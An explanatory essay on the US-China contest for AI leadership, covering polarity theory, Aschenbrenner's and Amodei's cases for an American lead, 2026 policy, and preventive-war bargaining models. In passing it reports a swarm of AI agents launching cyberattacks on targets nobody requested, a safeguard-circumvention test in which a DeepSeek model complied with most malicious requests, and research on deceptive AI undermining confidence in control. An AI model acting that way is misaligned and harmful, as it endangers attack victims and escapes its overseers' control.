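# The United States and China in the contest for AI leadership, and whether one power, two or many will dominate

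## What AI leadership and world order mean in this debate

American companies build most of the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems and control most of the computing power that runs them, and Chinese companies come second in both. Many officials in Washington and many AI executives think that whichever country leads in AI will shape the world order, meaning the distribution of power among states and the rules that the strongest states set for the rest. But "lead" and "world order" are both loose terms, so people who agree on the facts about chips and models can still disagree about which country is ahead, or about what being ahead would bring.

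### Polarity and primacy

Political scientists usually describe a world order by counting its great powers, the states strong enough to shape the international system and not only their own region. This count is called the system's polarity. A system with one great power is unipolar, a system with two is bipolar, and a system with three or more is multipolar.

The standard example of unipolarity is the period after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, pointed out that the United States was set to spend more on defense in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, and that its economy was twice the size of Japan's, the next largest. They were most impressed that it led in every kind of power at once. The Cold War, from about 1947 to 1991, was bipolar, although the Soviet economy at its peak was only about 44 percent the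 size of the American one, according to Lind (2024) in *Back to Bipolarity*. The best-known example of multipolarity is Europe on the eve of the First World War, which Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper use in the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023). They add that a multipolar system can be "unbalanced", with a few states well ahead of the other poles.

Primacy, which is easy to confuse with unipolarity, is the position of the single strongest state, whether or not that state can dictate to the others. Britain had primacy in this sense in the early 1870s because it had the leading navy and the leading commercial economy, but there were several other great powers. Brooks and Wohlforth note that France and Russia each had stronger armed forces overall, and that the United States matched Britain's 24 percent share of the six leading powers' combined gross domestic product (GDP, the value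 of what an economy produces in a year). Robert Jervis's *International Primacy* (1993) defines primacy more strictly, as being "much more powerful than any other state" on crude measures such as output and the size of the armed forces. The United States in 2002 would easily meet that definition, but Britain in the 1870s probably would not.

### Why scholars cannot agree on today's system

After the Cold War, most scholars agreed that the world was unipolar, but that consensus is gone. The political scientist Daniel Drezner reported that when the journal Foreign Affairs asked international relations scholars whether the world was still closer to unipolar than to anything else, their answers covered the full range.

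In 2023 Brooks and Wohlforth still put the United States "safely above China and far, far above every other country". Those who share this view rely mostly on military and financial figures. The organizers of the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of security officials, gathered them in a 2025 report: the United States runs at least 128 overseas bases and accounts for almost 40 percent of the world's defense spending, more than twice China's share. The dollar remains the main reserve currency.

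Jennifer Lind, a colleague of theirs at Dartmouth College, thinks that the world is bipolar. Lind starts from a list of the great powers between 1820 and 1990 on which scholars largely agree, checks which common measures of power fit that list, and works out how much of each a country needed to qualify. The threshold is fairly low. Great powers often had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's GDP and still competed hard with it. China meets the threshold, and on most measures it exceeds the Soviet Union at its peak. Japan and Germany have large enough economies but seem unlikely to build the armed forces to match. India and Russia come close on economic size but fall far short on military spending. That leaves the United States and China as the only two great powers, a conclusion Lind has since restated in *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025). If Lind is right, China does not have to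 overtake the United States, in AI or in anything else, to remain a serious rival.

Ashford and Cooper call much the same world unbalanced multipolarity. They give more weight to economic growth among middle powers, states below the top two that can still act with some independence. The shift is clearest in economics. According to the Munich organizers, the economic output of BRICS, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, overtook that of the G7 group of rich democracies in 2018, when measured by what money buys in each country.

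Much of this debate is about how strong the second most powerful country must be to count as a pole, and there is no official threshold. Joshua Shifrinson, in a reply to Brooks and Wohlforth posted by CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, calls unipolarity "an artifact of the past", though he agrees that the United States is the most powerful country in the world. Scholars also disagree about what to measure. The most widely used index of national power, CINC, includes steel production and population, which were better measures of strength in the wars of the last century than in those of this one. Michael Beckley, who thinks that common measures overrate populous countries, prefers to multiply GDP by GDP per person. Under that formula, a country with the same GDP as another but four times the population scores a quarter as much. China has roughly four times the population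 of the United States, so the choice of formula greatly affects how the two compare. Scholars disagree even in hindsight. Ashford and Cooper found three analyses of the year 1919, one classing it as unipolar, one as balanced multipolarity and one as unbalanced multipolarity.

American officials have also moved away from the idea of a unipolar world. Marco Rubio called unipolarity "an anomaly" soon after becoming secretary of state in 2025. *The Unipolar Delusion* (Gvalia and Lebanidze, 2026) argues that Washington has changed its language more than its behavior.

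### Four ways to lead in AI

"Leading in AI" has at least four meanings, and the ranking of countries changes with the one chosen.

The most familiar meaning of AI leadership is having the best models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make most of them. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. These counts show how broad each country's effort is, but not how far ahead its best model is. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, put China's top models only months behind.

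A country can also lead in compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models. The American advantage looks larger here. Segal gives the United States about 75 percent of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips as of May 2025, and China 15 percent. An essay in Foreign Affairs puts the shares at roughly 70 and 10 percent. Segal compares countries, while the essay compares the companies that control the machines, but the American share is far larger in both estimates.

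The third meaning is diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy and into everyday use, as distinct from its invention. The United States leads in models and compute but ranks low on this measure. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI in the first quarter of 2026, which put the country 21st in the world. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 percent, although it makes few of the models its people use. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *微软报告* (2026) that the American share rose to 33.0 percent by the second quarter, while the country's rank stayed the same.

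An earlier round of Microsoft's figures, reported in THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), put the United States ahead of China in AI use, at 26.3 percent to 15.4. The Chinese figure is less reliable than most. Microsoft scales up anonymized data on the use of its own products to whole populations, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in parts of China. A more basic problem is that the figures count people who have used an AI product, so a student with a chatbot counts the same as an engineer who has automated a production line. Kahl and Mitre think that China is ahead in industrial adoption, because it installs more industrial robots than any other country and has begun to run "dark factories" that work around the clock without people.

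Military application is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because armed forces do not publish what they can do. It covers uses such as sorting intelligence, speeding up decisions and guiding autonomous weapons. Kahl and Mitre see a structural advantage for China, whose government requires civilian technology firms and the armed forces to work together, while American agencies buy slowly and get no early access to the newest models. Segal describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026 over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. The American military was using Anthropic's model Claude in its operations in Iran at the time, so the dispute shows friction between the government and an AI company but hardly suggests that the military lacks AI.

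### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

If AI were an ordinary technology, leading in it would bring ordinary benefits, such as faster growth and better weapons. The larger claims about world order depend on the idea that AI may become more than an ordinary technology.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Writers in Washington often use a more demanding definition. Kahl and Mitre, for example, describe AGI as a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. That is closer to what others call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are therefore hard to compare.

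An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI does much of the work of improving AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. An explosion could turn a small lead into a large one. When progress is steady, a country six months behind reaches the leader's present level in six months, by which time the leader has advanced about the same distance again. In an explosion, the leader might make several years' worth of ordinary progress in those six months, so the gap in ability would grow even if the follower stayed six months behind. Segal similarly argues that middle powers might never catch up after an explosion.

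In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve complete world domination. This is a much stronger condition than primacy, and stronger than unipolarity. In 2002 the United States had no rival in any major kind of power, but it still could not settle many problems abroad alone.

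### How the language of a race took hold

American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. How well that goal describes what Beijing wants today is disputed. American companies soon found the rivalry useful. In 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind its Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission on AI led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter limits on sales of chip-making equipment.

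In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. These export controls, legal limits on selling such goods to given countries, became the main American tool for slowing China down. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Over the next two years, the idea spread among officials that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever reached it first a lasting, decisive advantage. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to race to and acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

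President Trump continued to treat AI as a race but changed what counted as winning. In July 2025 his administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". The plan likens the contest to the space race, a comparison that an essay in Lawfare rejects because AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack", that is, on American chips, models and software. Selling advanced chips to China looks reckless if victory means reaching AGI first, but if it means having the most users, refusing to sell them may only push China to build its own.

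Transformer's history openly criticizes the race story, and its author has worked with a researcher who calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". But it shows that many who spread the story had something to gain, from defense contracts to lighter regulation. In 2017, for instance, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later judged this to be a sales pitch. Such motives do not make the story false, and according to the same history, some advocates sincerely believe it. By 2026 the two governments were also talking. Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met more than once that year, and after their September summit Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI, as Axios reported that month in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue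 amid AI tensions".

Some people who follow this contest think the United States must gain a decisive advantage before China overtakes it. Others expect China's scale to put it ahead, some doubt that either country will dominate, and some argue that racing for superiority defeats its own purpose. They disagree about how large the American lead is and whether any lead can become lasting dominance. They also view China's leaders differently and are unsure what a new leader in Beijing would change. Even those who agree on all of this may disagree about whether the world would be safer with one dominant power, two or several.

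## The case that the United States must gain a decisive lead first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for reaching superintelligence before China in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a more cautious case since early 2025. The Trump administration also wants American dominance in AI, but it focuses mostly on markets and technical standards.

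### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's case runs in five steps:

1. Superintelligence is near. He expected AGI around 2027, and superintelligence about a year later, once AI was doing the work of AI researchers.
2. Whoever has superintelligence will have overwhelming military power. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would design new weapons day and night, and their owners would "wield complete dominance over those who don't" have them.
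3. China can compete. It can build power plants and data centers faster than the United States, and it can steal the algorithms that American labs discover.
4. A dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent.
5. Only a clear American lead leaves time to make AI safe and lets Washington set the terms for everyone else.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that China could still compete in AI, although many people in the industry thought export controls had made that impossible. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometer chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he judged Huawei's best AI chip to be only two to three times worse for the money than an equivalent from Nvidia. He thought China could afford the difference because chips are only part of what a data center costs. He expected electricity to be the main limit on the largest clusters, and in the previous decade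 China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

American labs had better algorithms, an advantage that Aschenbrenner thought might soon be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. But he considered the labs' security so poor that China could steal the algorithms, since someone could explain the essentials of a new method in an hour-long phone call. He thought it would be worse still if China stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. China could then use the model to improve AI, perhaps with less caution than the Americans, and overtake them.

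The claim that a dictatorship could become permanent rests partly on manpower. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse orders or join a coup. Robots programmed to obey would do neither, and AI could check every citizen for signs of disloyalty. Aschenbrenner admits he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends. He also says he does not know which values are right, so he wants a world in which people can still correct their mistakes. This is a better argument than a simple appeal to American values, but it counts against any government with that much power, including the US government.

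### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in troops, tanks or artillery, and the Iraqis had had plenty of time to dig in. An attacker would normally want three to five times the numbers of a dug-in defender. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, mainly guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

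Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, each year would bring at least ten years' worth of ordinary progress. A country two or three years ahead would then have the kind of advantage over every other country that the coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. In a very fast intelligence explosion, he thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

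The comparison probably makes technology look more decisive than it was. Coalition aircraft had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began. The coalition had also already fielded its advanced weapons and trained crews to use them, whereas a country that led in AI would still have to turn new designs into working weapons. Aschenbrenner expects automated factories to make this quick, but that is a further assumption. China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not.

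### Amodei's two worlds

Amodei reached a similar conclusion by thinking about chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks at a lower cost, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. Some people concluded that export controls had failed, but Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they now mattered even more.

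He reasoned that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on training better models. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought several American companies would certainly have the chips by then, but was unsure whether China would.

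Amodei expected a bipolar world in which both countries had such AI if China got its millions of chips, and otherwise a unipolar world, at least for a time, in which only the United States and its allies had it. He was unsure how long that would last, but because AI can help build smarter AI, he thought a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amodei is counting countries with powerful AI, not great powers. By Lind's thresholds, China would still be a great power in his unipolar world, at least at first.

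Amodei did not expect two equal AI powers to balance each other for long. If China's models were as good as America's, he thought, it could direct more talent, money and attention to their military use, and it already had a large industrial base. Parity in AI could therefore lead to Chinese dominance in everything else. He gave no figures for this. Kahl and Mitre point out that Beijing makes its technology firms work with the armed forces, which supports his argument somewhat. But the United States spends more than twice as much on defense as China, which weakens it.

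A year later, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gave a different reason for not settling for a balance of power. He imagines several powers with AI strong enough to hold each other off, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own. He wants a coalition of democracies to be dominant enough to contain autocracies as well as defend itself. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first in his list of threats, which also includes democratic governments and AI companies. He would ban democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

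### How a lead could buy time for safety

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei gave another reason for wanting a lead, one that does not depend on military dominance. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could spend six months making sure its own systems were safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, neither could stop without falling behind, and each would also have to worry about whether the other's AI was safe. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that developers may need to pause for about six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which a country with a two-month lead would not dare to do.

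Amodei told his interviewer that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its rival back. Accelerating uses up the time that the lead was meant to provide. Export controls widen the gap without using up that time, which is why someone worried about safety might care so much about chips. Amodei expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. He agreed that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but thought this would be too late to matter.

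An agreement with China would be another way to gain time, but Amodei was doubtful because no authority can bind both countries the way a single law can bind all the American companies. He guessed that treaties might make things "10% safer", which he thought was worth having, and said that only very strong evidence of a danger to every country would achieve more.

The calculation of two years minus six months assumes that the leader will actually stop and use the time, which critics of racing doubt. Competition inside the United States is also a problem, because a company with an American rival two months behind it gains little room from China being two years behind. Amodei answers that the law can hold back all the companies together, but in November 2026 he was still proposing such a law.

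### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two scenarios for competition between the United States and China at the end of the 2020s. The company expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. In the scenario it hopes for, Washington has closed the gaps in its export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains the advantage by deploying them faster across its economy and armed forces.

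The paper is less dramatic than Aschenbrenner's essay. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The company expects a continuing contest over who sets the rules for AI. But the paper repeats the argument about safety and adds some evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results from safety evaluations as of the previous year. When a US government center tested models using a common method for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these labs and would benefit from tighter limits on them, though the government ran the DeepSeek test.

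By September Amodei wanted American companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believed that an extra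 year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could gain that time without giving up the American lead.

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argued that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the free, modifiable models that everyone else builds on. Leavy argued that Amodei's plan would damage America's chances of both.

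Amodei still holds his original aim. In November, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. The essay proposes safety talks with China alongside continued export controls. On December 6 he said that the United States should pause only as part of a global pause that included China. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he put the chances of that at "very low" but added that "we should try". Betz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that any such pause would also have to be verifiable.

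Amodei's view of self-improving AI has changed more. In January 2025 he thought it might turn a temporary American lead into a lasting one. In November 2026 he asked for legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A country that accepts such limits gives up its fastest route to a decisive advantage, at least for a while. He still wants the United States to lead, but mainly by enough that it can be careful without falling behind.

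### What Washington means by dominance

The US government uses stronger language than Amodei, but its ambition is in some ways smaller. The AI Action Plan calls for "global dominance", arguing that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. One of its main policies is to promote exports of American AI technology. The National Security Strategy of late 2025 also calls for American technology and standards to drive the world forward, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. This kind of dominance is closer to primacy than to a decisive strategic advantage, because a country can supply most of the world's AI without being able to disarm its rivals.

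Trump put the point more bluntly, responding to Amodei's September essay by declaring that whoever wins AI, wins, as Leavy reports. Later that month he hosted Xi Jinping at the summit that led to the dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. Days after the summit, Trump met the heads of the big technology companies at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms he gave them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

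The president also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as reported in The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. Yet at the summit the two countries had also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The administration seems willing to talk to Beijing about accidents but not to let those talks slow American companies down. It has still addressed safety at home. Amodei notes that the White House's accord on superintelligence encouraged steps similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators.

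### Whose lead, and what it is for

The Action Plan calls for an American lead, with allies mostly as customers for American technology. Aschenbrenner and Amodei more often speak of a lead shared by democracies, but in practice the allies would be junior partners. In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, every frontier lab is in the United States. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have some influence, especially over whether export controls work, because companies there make many of the chips and the machines needed to produce them. But they would depend on Washington, or on a few American companies, for the most powerful AI.

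A lead could also help the United States get a treaty. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on building its own. His model is the nuclear nonproliferation system, in which countries got help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for giving up the bomb. He thinks an earlier treaty would collapse, because a few months of secret work could give a country that cheated a decisive advantage.

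A weakness of Aschenbrenner's deal is that China's leaders would have to trust an unenforceable promise from a country about to become overwhelmingly powerful. They might prefer to attack before that happened. He sees this danger and hopes that the offer itself would reduce it. Under Amodei's plan of September 2026, Washington could seek an agreement with Beijing while the two are still competing, because he says the plan's steps need not happen strictly in order.

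### Which premises the conclusion needs

Aschenbrenner's conclusion would largely hold even if some of his premises were false. If superintelligence came in 2035 instead of 2028, the United States would have the same reasons to lead and more time to act on them. Chinese domination would also be worth preventing even if it were temporary.

The conclusion depends on a lead in AI bringing overwhelming power over other states. If AI brings only faster growth and better weapons, a country that came second would be worse off but could live with it. The conclusion also holds only if China is a serious competitor, because otherwise the United States would win without any special effort. Chinese dominance would have to be enough worse than American dominance to justify the risks of racing. The conclusion also requires that no reliable agreement can be reached beforehand and that the winner can control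 what it has built. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, makes a similar point about Aschenbrenner's proposal that the government take over the leading labs, and thinks that research on deceptive behavior in AI has weakened the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about control. The swarm of agents that alarmed Amodei is further evidence against that optimism.

The link between a lead in AI and military domination has drawn the most criticism. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models becomes domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should count for so little beside it. Bauschard adds that if AI does become powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it. Bauschard accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter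 attack. But they can deter attack without a decisive lead, as long as they keep up or nearly do.

Amodei's argument about safety holds up against most of these objections, because a two-year lead could leave time for six months of testing even if it never brought military dominance. But it supports a more modest conclusion, that the United States should stay comfortably ahead.

### How the forecasts about China turned out

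Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarizes Aschenbrenner's boldest forecast about China, that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. By then Chinese labs had copied a good deal from American ones, but mostly through distillation, a method he had not stressed. Anthropic describes labs that opened thousands of fraudulent accounts, collected the answers of American models and trained their own models on them. This gives the copier much of a model's ability without its weights or the methods behind it. The known copying did not require breaking into a lab, but spies may also have stolen algorithms undetected, so the forecast is hard to call simply wrong.

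Aschenbrenner was too optimistic about Chinese chips. He thought it quite likely that China could make 7-nanometer chips on a large scale within a few years, though he called the quantity an open question. According to an analysis cited by Anthropic, Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Leading Chinese labs say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints. Aschenbrenner was right that China would have plenty of energy, but so far it has lacked the chips to use it.

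Dubach finds a similar pattern across the essay, with better forecasts about computing and energy than about politics. Aschenbrenner expected the American government to treat AI increasingly as a security project, but it made commercial deals and loosened some export controls.

Recent evidence also fits poorly with Amodei's forecast that the number of chips China could get would decide whether the world had one AI power or two. In May 2026 China was badly short of chips, yet Anthropic estimated that China's best models were only several months behind America's, while stressing that such estimates are uncertain. The company blames distillation and gaps in the export controls. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, more than the $1 billion that Amodei thought smugglers could hide but well short of the $10 billion he thought they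 could not. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The controls allow this because they cover the sale of chips, not their remote use. In early 2025 Amodei considered remote use a less urgent problem because the United States could cut it off at any moment, but Anthropic now wants Washington to do so.

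## Whether a closing window justifies acting now

The second half of the argument for an American lead concerns timing. Even Amodei expects Chinese chipmakers to catch up eventually. If the American lead is temporary, it seems to follow that Washington should use it while it lasts. Leaders of declining states have long reasoned this way about armies and economies, and political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when the reasoning holds.

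### Power transitions and the preventive motive

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that great powers are most likely to fight during a power transition, when a rising state approaches or passes the leading one. In his theory, the leading state has built an international order that suits itself and its allies, and only a challenger that has grown strong and dislikes this order goes to war to change it. Supporters of the theory say this explains why the transition from Britain to the United States was peaceful. The American economy overtook the British one in the late 1870s, but the Americans were broadly happy with the British-led order and mainly wanted a bigger share of it.

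The theory is less clear about who attacks and when. Jack Levy reviews its history in DiCicco, Chong and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-2* (2020). Organski first thought that the challenger would attack before it caught up with the leader. In 1980 he and Jacek Kugler studied more cases and concluded that it attacked afterwards. Later researchers defined parity as the point where the challenger has 80 percent of the leader's power, but still disagreed about whether war was more likely before or after the challenger overtook the leader. Levy points out that a challenger that attacks early will probably lose, when it could simply wait until it is stronger.

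The leading state has the opposite incentive. If it expects its relative power to fall, it would rather fight now than later. Political scientists call this the preventive motive. In *The Origins of Major War*, Dale Copeland argues that it is the main explanation of major wars, and that they usually begin with a dominant military power that fears decline. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further and claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest".

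Germany in 1914 is the usual example. Its leaders accepted a serious risk of a European war partly because Russia's army was growing and they expected to be in a worse position a few years later.

### Why the two sides cannot simply make a deal

Fear of decline does not fully explain a war. Wars are expensive, so both sides would be better off if the rising state made enough concessions to keep the peace. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that a commitment problem prevents this. The rising state can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it will have reason to demand more, and no world government can make it keep that promise.

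On this account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it expects an attack. In 1914, Russia might sincerely have wanted to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not push too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia could have pushed harder without a war, because Austria would have had to give way, so the promise would have meant little. The problem arises even when both sides understand each other's intentions perfectly.

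*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that whether a shift in power leads to war depends mostly on its size and speed. War destroys resources, so two states that avoid it have more to divide between them. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far in a single period that this gain cannot make up for what the declining state will lose. A slow decline usually leaves room for a deal, but an intelligence explosion might shift power too suddenly for one, which is why the idea matters so much to the argument about AI.

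### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. Each state values a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit now, so holding it forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The declining state would win a war today with a probability of 0.8 and would lose 1 from the fighting itself. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7.

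Now suppose that the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.75 next year and stay there. From then on, the rising state will concede only enough to prevent a war, which is what the declining state could get by fighting then, or 0.75 × 10 − 1 = 6.5. That is worth 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85 today. This year the rising state can offer at most the whole prize, worth 1, so peace is worth at most 6.85. Fighting now is worth 7, so the declining state fights. If its chance fell only to 0.77, peace could be worth 7.03 and it would wait. The break-even point is a fall of about 0.033.

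| Fall in chance of winning | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Best peaceful offer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 7 | 6.85 | Fight |
| 0.03 | 1 | 7 | 7.03 | Wait |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Either |
| Any | 20 | −12 | 1 | Wait |

The model assumes that the winner of a war keeps the prize forever, that the two sides can divide it in any proportion, that both know the odds and the costs, and that neither minds risk for its own sake. It also assumes that the rising state makes all the demands, which affects the result a great deal. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers instead, so it can keep everything except what its rival could win by fighting. With the same numbers, and a war that also costs the rising state 1, the declining state's chance of winning would have to fall by more than about 0.23 before fighting early became the better choice.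 A state that expects to remain a strong negotiator therefore has much less reason to fight early.

The rising state might also limit its own growth in power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that states often do this by creating demilitarized zones or giving up weapons programs. In AI, the equivalent might be a limit on computing power that the other side could verify.

The cost of war matters even more than these assumptions. In this example, even the steepest decline doesn't justify a war that costs 7 or more, because the declining state would do at least as well by enjoying the prize for one more year and then giving it up. If a nuclear war costs 20, fighting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 20, or −12, which is worse than surrendering the prize at once. Fighting would be better than surrender only if the prize were worth more than 25.

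People who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage can accept this arithmetic and still reach a different conclusion, because they think national survival is at stake. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that either country would readily go to war over a nuclear-armed rival's AI program. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion.

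The model is less useful for predicting what nuclear powers would do instead of fighting. In it, a declining state that will never fight gives up everything after a year, because only the rising state makes demands. In reality the rising state would fear a nuclear war too. Fearon describes this situation in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk may win. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon therefore thinks a Chinese or American lead in AGI would be unlikely to justify panic or an all-out arms race, provided AI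 does not undo nuclear deterrence.

### When acting means racing or denying chips

Few people in Washington want a war with China over AI. Calls to act now are usually calls to build more powerful AI quickly or to keep advanced chips out of China. Both would involve much smaller losses than war, and the model partly supports the second. If export controls meant that America's chance of winning fell by 0.03 instead of 0.05, the best peaceful outcome would improve from 6.85 to 7.03. Controls would be worth having if the losses they caused were less than 0.18, and they would also remove the reason for war.

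Chip controls, unlike victory in the model, don't settle anything permanently. If they only delay the same fall by a year, the United States faces the same choice a year later. The delay has to be useful for something else, such as the safety work Amodei wants to do before China catches up. And if nuclear weapons make war far too destructive to fight whatever the odds of winning, improving those odds is worth little. The case for controls would then have to rest on other benefits, such as economic influence or safer AI.

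Acting now may also provoke the other side. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in standard models a rising state keeps the peace while it grows, yet Germany and Japan were both weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a few months after the United States cut off its oil. Chips differ from oil in that China can keep most of its economy running without the best ones. But a country that expects foreign restrictions to stop its growth no longer has the usual reason to be patient.

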